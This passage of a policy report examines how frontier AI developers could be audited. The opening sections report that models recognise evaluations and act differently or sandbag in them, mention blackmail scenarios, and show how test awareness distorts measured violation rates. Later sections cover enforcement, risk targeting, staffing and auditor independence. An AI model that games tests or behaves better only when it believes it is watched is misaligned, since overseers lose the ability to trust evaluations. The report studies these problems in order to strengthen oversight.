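The model seldom mentioned these suspicions. It mentioned a possible test in 1.1 percent of its turns, while another 6.5 percent showed internal signs of suspicion without any mention of it. A further 9.4 percent were ambiguous. Excluding these, an auditor who read only the model's words would have noticed about one suspicion in seven. Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough that, with other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

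Anthropic was less confident about an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In the model's system card, quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains why it left out the full results of one set of tests, which placed the model in extreme situations where it could blackmail or even try to kill someone. The model often said that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how it would act in a real emergency. The tests were many similar variants of only three scenarios. By Okat's argument, adding more variants would do little if they all share the feature that reveals the test.

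A model that recognises a test might act more carefully because it expects someone to check its work, or less carefully because it thinks its actions will have no real consequences. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Li and colleagues cite experiments on several models in which researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness and safety-related behaviour changed. Recognising a test therefore affects behaviour in at least some models, though a developer would have to measure how much for each new one.

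### Why a surprise date does not hide a test from the model

Keeping an audit's date secret makes window dressing harder for the developer, but the model can still adapt to the test. It responds to the text and tools it is given, which are the same whether the auditor announced the test six months ago or began it without warning.

Suppose a model correctly identifies 80 percent of tests but also misclassifies 20 percent of real conversations as tests. It would score 0.8 on the scale used by Li and colleagues. Suppose it also breaks a safety rule in 1 percent of the conversations it classifies as tests and 5 percent of those it classifies as real.

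| | Announced audit | Surprise audit | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations the model takes for tests | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Conversations in which it breaks the rule | 1.8% | 1.8% | 4.2% |

Both audits would find a violation rate of 1.8 percent, less than half the true rate of 4.2 percent. Monthly audits would repeat this error 12 times a year. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

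Unannounced audits could still prevent a developer from specially training or adjusting a model just beforehand, but they would not remove any existing ability the model had to recognise tests.

Examining records of real use is the closest equivalent to testing cars on the road. An auditor could randomly sample past conversations from a developer's logs, or past tasks carried out by the developer's own AI agents. The model's behaviour in these records has already happened, so the audit cannot change it. But the auditor would need a secure way to read private conversations. The records may also contain too few of the rare events that matter most, such as someone seeking help with a biological attack, so auditors would still need artificial tests for those.

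A test can also start from a real conversation, with the new model writing the next reply. Li and colleagues found, in a version of this method, that the style of the model in the original conversation still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test, even after the new model rewrote the last nine messages. Such tests may be more realistic than invented ones, but they don't exactly reproduce how people will use the new model.

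When auditors can't make a test realistic enough, they can limit what they conclude from it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that test results can still be informative when models recognise the tests, but that they support narrower claims. In the example above, an auditor could say that the model broke the rule in 1.8 percent of test conversations and could recognise most of them as tests, but not that customers would see the same rate. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

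### Varying what auditors check

An audit can vary in its date, scope and method, and each kind of variation deals with a different form of adaptation.

| Problem | Surprise date | New questions or scenarios | Different evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer improves safeguards only for the audit | Helps | Little effect | Logs from the whole year |
| The developer has trained the model for a known test | Little effect | Helps | Records of real use |
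| The developer publishes only its best results | Little effect | Little effect | A full list of tests, checked against computing logs |
| The model recognises the test | No effect | Helps if they resemble real use | Records of real use |

An auditor can vary the scope of an audit by closely examining the security of model weights one year and the decision to release a model the next, with a smaller random check of everything else. But a developer that knows the rotation can neglect whatever is not due for close examination. The auditor could also vary the method by interviewing engineers about a safeguard one year and asking them to demonstrate it the next.

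Changing methods makes results harder to compare. If a developer scores 70 percent on one test and 85 percent on a different test the following year, it may have improved or the second test may have been easier. Changes also cost money, because the auditor has to design new tests and check that they work.

As a compromise, auditors can keep part of each test the same and replace the rest every time. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests in the repeated part and 75 percent in the new part. If the two parts are equally difficult, the 20-point gap suggests that the developer has trained the model for the repeated requests, perhaps unintentionally. The auditor could check the difficulty beforehand by trying both parts on a model trained on neither. A small gap would be less informative, because the model might recognise both parts as tests and behave better in them than it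 does with customers.

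## Choosing whom and what to audit by risk

An auditor who varies what to check each year still has to decide what to examine most closely. Regulators that oversee many companies usually concentrate on those most likely to break the rules or cause serious harm, which is called risk targeting. Risk targeting can make a small number of inspections more effective, but companies that regulators consider safe may realise they are unlikely to be inspected.

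### Harrington's two groups

The EPA rarely pursues the pollution violators it observes, according to *Regulatory dealing*. Those it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying. Yet firms comply much of the time. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, explained this with a model in which the regulator treats firms differently based on their record.

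The regulator divides companies into a lenient group, with few inspections and small fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and larger fines. A company caught breaking the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one. If an inspector finds it complying there, it may move back.

Suppose complying costs a company $2 million a quarter and the largest possible fine is $1 million. Ordinary inspections could never make this company comply, because being fined every quarter would still cost less than complying. Now suppose companies in the lenient group have a 10 percent chance of being inspected each quarter, and a company caught violating the rules is only moved to the strict group. In the strict group, the chance of inspection is 50 percent, a company caught violating the rules is fined $1 million, and a company found complying returns to the lenient group.

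| Company's policy | Average cost per quarter | Share of time in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $2 million | 100% |
| Violate in the lenient group, comply in the strict group | $333,000 | 17% |
| Always violate | $500,000 | 0% |

A company that follows the middle policy spends an average of ten quarters in the lenient group, where it pays nothing, and then two in the strict group, where complying costs $2 million a quarter. That is cheaper than staying in the strict group forever and paying a fine every other quarter. The company therefore complies while in the strict group, even though complying costs four times the expected fine, an effect economists call leverage.

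The scheme encourages compliance by giving companies in the strict group a chance to return to the lenient one. If a company found complying had only a 10 percent chance of returning, it would spend an average of 20 quarters in the strict group, and always violating would be cheaper. A company that valued each quarter 10 percent less than the one before would also prefer to violate all the time, because the benefit of returning comes too late. Even when the scheme works, the company in this example complies only one-sixth of the time.

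Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars and the expected fine in the strict group was 150. The model predicted that everyone in the strict group would comply if they had a 90 percent chance of leaving it after a clean inspection, and that nobody would if the chance was 10 percent. Participants violated 37 percent of the time with the higher chance and 49 percent with the lower one. The effect of leverage was in the predicted direction but much weaker than the model predicted.

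There is less evidence from real companies. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, which were inspected more often for one or two quarters after a violation. They also cite a Canadian study of petroleum storage, where inspections deterred later violations only slightly. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) points out that Harrington's result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and have known compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the puzzle, in which the EPA tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

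A harsher scheme adds a third group for habitual offenders, which companies can never leave. In theory this greatly reduces violations, but only if inspectors never make mistakes. If they sometimes wrongly find a violation, every company eventually ends up in the third group and the regulator has to inspect all of them all the time. Auditors of AI developers will make such mistakes because they will have to interpret vague frameworks, so a developer on a stricter schedule needs a way off it.

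A regulator that finds a violation can also audit earlier periods. In a laboratory study by James Alm and others, described by Cason and Gangadharan, auditing earlier years after a violation produced better compliance than auditing later years. Participants who faced only later audits could cheat until they were caught and then comply for two rounds. Pollution inspectors often can't measure last year's emissions, but an AI auditor with reliable logs could investigate how long a violation had lasted.

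### Escalating penalties under the Clean Air Act

The EPA's enforcement of the US Clean Air Act resembles Harrington's model. The agency can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations as a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. The plant keeps this status until it has resolved every outstanding violation, including minor ones. One Texas oil refinery received this status in 2011 after someone wrongly closed a valve and caused a leak. When the refinery had another small release in 2012, the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The status ended in 2013, after the refinery had invested twice in better equipment and monitoring.

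Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this escalation. They used records of about 108,000 plants from 2007 to 2013 to model when a plant invests in reducing pollution. Fines were about 13 times higher for high priority violators than for ordinary violators, while the pollution damage was only 1.7 times higher. The EPA thus penalized first violations lightly and kept its heavy penalties for plants that failed to fix them.

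The table shows what the model predicts under other fines. Amounts are averages per plant per quarter, including plants that comply.

| Policy | Fines | Pollution damage | Plants with high priority status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Same fine for all violators, pollution unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
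| Double fines for high priority violators | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |

Removing escalation would raise pollution damage by 164 percent, and preventing that increase would require more than six times as much in fines. But escalating more steeply than the EPA already did would add little. These estimates are imprecise, and they assume that plants correctly anticipate how the regulator will treat them. Blundell and colleagues also changed only the fines and the cost of the status, not the inspection rate for each kind of plant. The study is therefore stronger evidence for escalating penalties than for inspecting repeat offenders more often.

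Illinois triples the maximum fine for AI developers after the first violation, but it requires yearly audits regardless of a developer's record. Air regulators do adjust the interval. A large American plant normally gets a full evaluation every two years, but EPA's *State Compliance Monitoring Expectations* allows a state to extend this to three years, based partly on the plant's compliance history.

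Whether a bad record justifies harsher treatment depends on how the company will respond. Shimshack and Ward (2019) argue that a regulator trying to minimise violations with limited resources shouldn't automatically punish a frequent violator more severely for another violation than it would an infrequent violator. If frequent violators hardly respond to enforcement, the same effort may prevent more violations when directed at other companies.

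### What inspectors know that a lottery does not use

In Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat, India, extra inspections had little effect, largely because the researchers assigned them at random. The researchers worked with the state pollution control board, which normally inspected many plants less often than its own rules required. The experiment raised the inspection frequency to the required minimum for a random set of plants.

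The plants that were inspected more often became more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but their compliance with the emission limits improved only slightly. The extra inspections mostly uncovered ordinary violations, whereas the board reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection cost a plant in the group with extra visits about half as much as one in the comparison group. Citations can be a misleading measure of success, because a regulator can double them without making the air much cleaner.

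When the board was free to choose which plants to inspect, those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten inspections a year, while half of the plants got less than one. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The board did this well even though Duflo and colleagues found that its information about plants' pollution was poor. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

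Regulators can also use statistics to choose whom to audit. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year, and OSHA tends to prioritise those with high past injury rates. Johnson and colleagues studied randomly assigned OSHA inspections and found that each prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries. They then used machine learning to predict which workplaces would improve most after an inspection.

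According to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024), OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to those workplaces. Over a decade, up to 16,000 fewer workers would have been injured, a gain worth nearly $1 billion. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done almost as well. OSHA did not use the algorithms, so these are estimates of what it could have achieved.

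The workplaces with the most predicted injuries may not be the ones where inspections would prevent the most. Inspecting a factory that is predicted to have 60 injuries prevents three if the inspection reduces injuries by 5 percent, while a 20 percent reduction at a factory with 30 predicted injuries prevents six. Predictions based on past records can also be wrong, because a factory that had many accidents three years ago may since have replaced its machines. AI developers change faster than most factories, so an old record is likely to be even less useful for them.

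### What targeting misses

A low risk rating weakens deterrence, and companies can learn that they have one. In the lenient group of Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, participants violated more than 70 percent of the time unless complying was almost free. A real company might comply more often to protect its reputation.

A regulator's records also cover only the places it has inspected. Suppose an inspection of either of two companies has a 20 percent chance of finding a violation. If the regulator inspects the first company ten times and the second once, its records will show about two violations at the first and probably none at the second. A regulator that uses those records to decide whom to inspect will keep returning to the first company.

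In Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, a regulator faces a risk that comes and goes unseen, such as a new way to evade tax. Detecting a violation proves that the risk is present. A period of monitoring with no detections makes the risk less likely, but once monitoring stops, the regulator's estimate drifts back towards the long-run average. If the chance that the risk is present is p, and nobody is monitoring, p changes at the rate

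ρ_L × (1 − p) − ρ_H × p

where ρ_L is the rate at which the risk appears and ρ_H the rate at which it disappears. With rates of 0.05 and 0.15 a month, the long-run average is 25 percent. A regulator certain that the risk was absent today should put it at about 17 percent in six months and 23 percent in a year. A clean audit thus loses most of its value within a year in this example.

Che and colleagues show that a short-sighted regulator, which monitors only when the immediate benefit exceeds the cost, gains nothing in the long run from its data. If the average risk is high enough to justify monitoring, this regulator eases off only when its estimate of the risk has fallen so far that the benefit of monitoring just equals the cost, so easing off saves no more than it loses. If the average risk is too low to justify monitoring, the regulator eventually stops and never learns that conditions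 have worsened. A regulator that also values what it will learn continues some monitoring at lower levels of risk. Violators therefore face more monitoring, which reduces violations.

This benefit disappears if the companies see the same data as the regulator, because they can then work out when monitoring will be light. This supports keeping some risk ratings confidential. But a developer can't challenge a mistake if it doesn't know why it faces extra audits. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge similar concerns about the transparency and fairness of machine learning. A regulator could publish the kinds of evidence it uses and explain a rating after the audit, while keeping current ratings private.

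Companies can also manipulate the evidence. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing workplaces by reported injury rates causes inspectors to visit many firms that comply fully and to miss firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet hurt anyone badly.

Developers may also avoid inspections by being hard to inspect. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a client who hires several contractors and has a limited inspection budget. Even when the contractors differ only in inspection cost, the best plan can be to ignore many of the expensive ones and spend the whole budget on the cheap ones. Contractors therefore gain by making inspections harder. Illinois lets developers keep auditors on their premises and restrict note-taking, which protects secrets but slows audits. A regulator could weaken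 this incentive by charging each developer the full cost of its audit, or by treating unnecessary obstacles as a reason to look more closely.

### How many audits to keep random

Random audits cover companies and activities that nobody suspects, so they can reveal what a risk rating misses. But they take time that the auditor could have spent on a more likely problem. As a rough estimate based on the Gujarat figures, if each chosen inspection achieves three times as much as a random one, making a fifth of inspections random reduces the immediate benefit by about 13 percent.

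| Share of inspections that are random | Immediate benefit lost | Improvement in the chosen inspections that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 20% | 13% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |

An improvement of 17 percent seems achievable where the regulator's information is poor, since Johnson and colleagues found that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. They could measure what inspections achieved at different workplaces because the inspections were assigned at random. As the regulator's knowledge grows, it learns less from each extra random inspection, so assigning half of inspections at random is probably too many in most industries. But some should remain random if risks keep changing.

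If only a small share of audits is chosen at random, those audits take time to produce useful results. If one in ten activities rated low-risk contains a violation, and an auditor always detects it, four random checks have a 34 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and twelve have a 72 percent chance. After 30 clean checks, the regulator could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in ten of these activities contains a violation. Five random checks at each of six frontier developers would provide those 30 in one year, though pooling them assumes that the developers are fairly similar.

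Auditors can also use the random checks to test the risk ratings. If they find violations in 30 percent of the activities they chose by risk and 5 percent of those drawn at random, the ratings are useful. If they find violations in 15 percent of both groups, the ratings work no better than random selection. The comparison is fair only if auditors use the same methods in both kinds of check. Otherwise, they may find more violations in the chosen activities only because they looked harder there.

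A 5 percent chance of a $1 million fine does very little to deter a frontier developer, so the main reason to keep some checks random is to learn from them.

### Choosing among a developer's activities

OSHA and its partners oversee millions of workplaces, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could have all of them audited every year. Targeting then mostly means deciding which activities to examine and how thoroughly.

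| Activity | What could raise its priority | What an apparently clean record could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Much more computing power, or an unexpected jump in test results | Tests that the developer has postponed |
| Internal use | AI agents get access to more sensitive systems | Agents' actions that nobody noticed |
| Releases | New abilities, or less time for testing than usual | Results that the developer left out |
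| Security of model weights | An attempted break-in, or a model more worth stealing | A theft that nobody detected |
| Incident handling | An outsider discovers an incident first | Incidents that staff never recorded |

The value of examining an activity is roughly

q × d × H

where q is the chance that it contains a violation, d is the detection probability, and H is the harm that fixing the violation would prevent. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of an error in a transparency report, an audit would find 90 percent of such errors, and fixing one prevents $5 million of harm. Checking the report is then worth $1.8 million. A lapse in the security of model weights might be only 10 percent likely, with a detection probability of 50 percent, but if fixing it prevents $500 million of harm, the check is worth $25 million.

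An auditor trying to find as many violations as possible would check the report, which has a 36 percent chance of yielding one, rather than security, which has a 5 percent chance. Regulators should therefore not judge auditors of AI developers by how many violations they find. The harm figures would be guesses for any real developer, but even a rough ranking would help an auditor avoid spending most of an audit on paperwork.

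### Signals for an extra audit

Hardly any audit results exist yet for testing warning signals about AI developers. But each candidate signal has weaknesses that are already apparent, and some are much better reasons to start an audit than to skip one.

**Capability jumps.** A sharp improvement in a model's capabilities suggests that its existing safeguards may no longer be enough, so many safety frameworks call for new evaluations when one occurs. It signals greater potential harm, whether or not the developer has broken a rule. But developers usually measure the jump themselves, so they can delay the signal by delaying their tests, unless a cloud company's computing records reveal the training run.

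A developer that looks hard for incidents will report more of them. If two developers each have ten incidents, and one detects and reports eight while the other reports two, the more careful developer appears four times as dangerous. Sending auditors to whoever reports most would therefore punish good monitoring. Incidents that outsiders discover first are a stronger sign of risk, because the developer neither prevented the incident nor noticed it first. Hugging Face's warning to OpenAI about its agents is an example.

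Waiting for incidents works especially badly when serious harm is rare. In Fallah and Jordan's model, a contractor loses its payment if neglecting safety causes harm. If that payment is a fixed share of the reward, no share can make the contractor take care without inspections when the chance of harm is below a certain threshold. The threshold is the cost of safety divided by the largest expected reward, so it is 1 percent if safety costs $10 million and the largest expected reward is $1 billion.

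**Whistleblower reports.** Employees can describe violations that never appear in official records. Suppose that one developer in ten has a serious hidden violation, that employees report 30 percent of these violations, and that they mistakenly report one at 3 percent of the other developers. A report would then raise the chance of a violation from 10 to 53 percent, while the lack of a report would lower it only to 7 percent. A report would therefore be a good reason to start an audit, even though the lack of one would be a weak reason to skip it.

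If a regulator audits a developer whenever an employee reports a problem, the audit can expose that employee. Adding random audits gives the employee some protection. If a regulator carries out six random audits a year and two prompted by reports, and all eight look the same from outside, a developer that is audited can infer only a one-in-four chance that someone reported it. The auditor would also have to examine some unrelated matters, because going straight to the reported problem would reveal the source.

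**Past findings.** A violation that a developer has failed to fix is a strong reason to return, as the EPA does with high priority violators, while one it fixed promptly is a weaker reason. The number of findings can mislead, because a thorough auditor will report more findings than a lenient one would at an equally careless developer. In Illinois, where developers choose their own auditors, basing extra scrutiny on the number of past findings would give them another reason to choose a lenient auditor. Having a second auditor recheck a random sample of each audit firm's work would show how much of the difference between two developers' findings came from their auditors.

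## Who carries out the audits, and how many they can do

Auditing a frontier developer or checking the auditors' work needs people who understand both AI models and auditing. Governments employ few such people, so a law that requires frequent audits may lead to late or superficial ones.

### What government bodies have

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts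 Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. The European Commission says the rest of the office includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants.

The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two of its staff moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the office's compliance and safety units alone need at least 200 people.

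More staff would not solve every problem. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how the Act could be enforced over the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Martino Lena (2026) adds in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still partly define what counts as safe and decide when to stop testing. An inspector with full access could confirm that a developer ran its tests but still have no rule for judging whether it ran enough.

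The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models but cannot compel developers to take part. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, including a temporary loan, and estimates that it would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan.

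IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. Under its assumptions about overheads, outside contracts and computing, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $84 million for about 185. The administration has asked for $28 million for 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026), which would pay for about 62. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

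CAISI has also lost some of its independence. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it has no permanent head. According to ABC News, its officials now report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of its senior staff there. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

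The centre has also stopped publishing its test results. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (June 2026) cites reports that the centre was ordered to stop. Unpublished results can still help the government respond to a dangerous model, but they do little for general deterrence, because other developers can't learn what the testers found.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a larger budget, roughly $80 million if it is eight times CAISI's, and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. But it is a research body that tests models by agreement with their developers, so it can't require an audit either.

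Even without inspectors, the state offices in California, New York and Illinois will need experts to read developers' reports critically, and will have to recruit them from the same small group as other employers. The Carnegie report on California's law, by Ziosi and others, had 18 writers and advisers. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

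| Body | Staff | Funding | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, about 40 of them in AI safety | Began with €46.5 million | Yes |
| US centre (formerly CAISI) | Funding for roughly 20 to 30 | $10 million a year, plus a loan | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About $80 million a year | No |
| State offices | No inspectors provided for by the state laws | Not set by the audit rules | They can receive required reports |

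### More audits or deeper ones

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare nine audit regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, and that examining a single threat, such as help with biological weapons, could take up to a dozen auditors. They call these figures rough because they scaled other industries' staffing to the $25 billion that generative AI was worth in the US in 2024. The generative AI industry has grown a great deal since.

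The AI Office's safety unit could form three teams of 12 if its staff did nothing else. If each examination took eight weeks, the teams could complete about 18 a year. Checking four threats at each of six developers would take 24 examinations.

A regulator in this position can do fewer audits or make each one shallower. Suppose it has a team of 12 auditors, each working 240 days a year, to cover six developers. That gives each developer 480 auditor-days a year. Suppose also that each audit takes 30 auditor-days of preparation, such as arranging secure access and learning what has changed since the last visit.

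| Audits of each developer per year | Auditor-days per audit | Left after preparation | Total left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 450 | 450 |
| 4 | 120 | 90 | 360 |
| 12 | 40 | 10 | 120 |

If audits were monthly, the team would spend three-quarters of its time on preparation and could not do some kinds of work at all. For example, if it takes 60 auditor-days to rerun a dangerous-capability test and compare the result with the developer's, the team would have time for one such test in a quarterly audit but none in a monthly audit. Frequent audits are better suited to quick checks, such as whether a monitoring system is switched on.

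A crowded schedule can also make inspectors less strict. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, 2020) examined about 12,000 food safety inspections in the United States. Inspectors cited nearly 4 percent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5 percent fewer when an inspection was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. After five hours of inspections, the hourly decline alone would reduce the number of violations cited by about a sixth.

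Inspectors also cited more violations at a business after inspecting an unrelated one that had done badly. An audit of an AI developer lasts weeks, so the hourly figures won't apply. But an auditor with another client waiting has a similar reason not to open a new line of inquiry on the last day, and one who has just audited a careless developer may be stricter with the next.

Inspections also fall behind when there are too few inspectors. In 2023, the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging reported in *Uninspected and Neglected* that more than a quarter of American nursing homes were overdue for their yearly inspection, and one in nine had not been inspected for two years. In about 30 states, at least a fifth of inspector positions were vacant. The pandemic had caused part of the backlog, but low pay made it hard for states to replace inspectors who left.

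An agency with even a modest staff shortage can't keep to a yearly schedule. If it has 100 homes to inspect and staff for 80 inspections a year, the average gap between inspections grows from 12 to 15 months. If urgent complaints then take up a quarter of the inspectors' time, the gap grows to 20 months. The AI Office could face the same problem, because a serious incident at one developer might occupy most of the safety unit for weeks.

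### The supply of private auditors

Private firms can expand faster than governments, but a shortage of qualified people is more likely to limit them than a shortage of money. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a person, a team of 12 would cost $4.2 million a year, less than 1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company that Illinois counts as a large developer.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he also says that auditors need access to staff more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Granting a large document request can therefore look like generous access but leave the auditors unable to finish on time.

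Existing firms tend to have half of the necessary skills. Technical evaluators know how to test a model, while accounting and security firms know how to check whether a company's controls work. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the article is right that the White House accord requires outside assessors without saying who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest.

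Quick, standardised checks are easier to supply. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' professional body and a certification company, AIUC, that combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly retesting is practical when the test is largely the same each time, but it would be much harder if auditors had to examine whether a developer had good reasons to release a model.

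Stein and colleagues suggest that private firms audit governance and most security measures, and run standard tests that need only a model's answers. Public bodies would handle tests that involve a model's internal workings or information that could help an attacker. This division would reserve scarce public staff for the most sensitive work. The researchers based their proposal on how other industries arrange their audits, but did not measure whether those arrangements work well.

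### What happens when the audited company pays

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict auditor may lose the contract. The clearest test of how much this matters is another experiment in Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

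Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half of them kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
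- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not pay more for a better report.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did, so the auditors had reported at most about one violation in eight. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as would be expected if someone had made them up so that plants would pass.

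The reform made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the problem was their incentives.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the deterrence model's terms, the reform raised the detection probability without changing the chance of an audit.

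The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment, for example, might achieve little without back-checks if auditors found it easier to invent readings than to visit the plant. A similar reform might also have a smaller effect in a country where auditors are already more honest.

Factory audits provide similar evidence. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at companies' suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when the same individual had audited the factory before. The study was observational, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

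Illinois, where developers choose their own auditors, could copy the Gujarat reform by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning auditors at random. With only a few qualified firms, developers could partly predict their assignments, but they couldn't pick the most lenient auditor.

Back-checking AI audits would need some adjustment. An engineer can measure the same chimney a week later, but a developer may have changed its model by then. A second team could instead rerun some of the auditor's tests on a saved copy of the model, or reread a sample of the same logs.

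The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. To limit conflicts of interest, the law bans fees that depend on the result and excludes auditors that sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

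These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts, including the case Desai describes, where a firm audits controls it helped to design. But the auditor's main incentive remains, because the platform still decides whether to hire the firm again. The European Commission can investigate platforms itself, so a lenient auditor risks embarrassment if officials later find a serious violation it missed. An auditor in Illinois faces less of that risk because the state has no inspectors to follow up.

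### Inspectors who work on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each site normally has at least two, who have offices there and can go almost anywhere a regular employee can without asking first. The commission's rules also forbid plant staff to announce that an inspector has arrived in an area, unless the inspector asks them to. Staff therefore know that inspectors are at the plant but can't predict what they will look at on a given morning.

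This arrangement largely avoids the rise and fall in compliance around scheduled visits. Resident inspectors also need less time to prepare because they already know the site. The plants' owners cover most of the cost through fees to the commission, but they have no say in whom it sends.

The SAFE AI Act would bring something similar to AI companies, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside them, according to Martino Lena. Placing two residents at each of six developers would take only 12 people, but two people could not cover every role in Chiodo's sense. A team of 12 at each developer would require 72 people and cost about $25 million a year at IFP's rate, nearly the whole budget the administration has requested for CAISI.

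In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers voluntarily admit outside evaluators. At Anthropic, evaluators would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove sensitive security, legal or commercial information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question. She also called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators would come to see things as the company does.

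The nuclear commission tries to prevent this by moving resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. The limit would probably have to be shorter for AI developers, because staff often move between companies and a resident inspector may hope for a job at the developer. Rotation also has a drawback, since each new inspector has to learn how the company works. With six developers, inspectors could rotate among them every year or two, but companies would then worry about their secrets reaching competitors.

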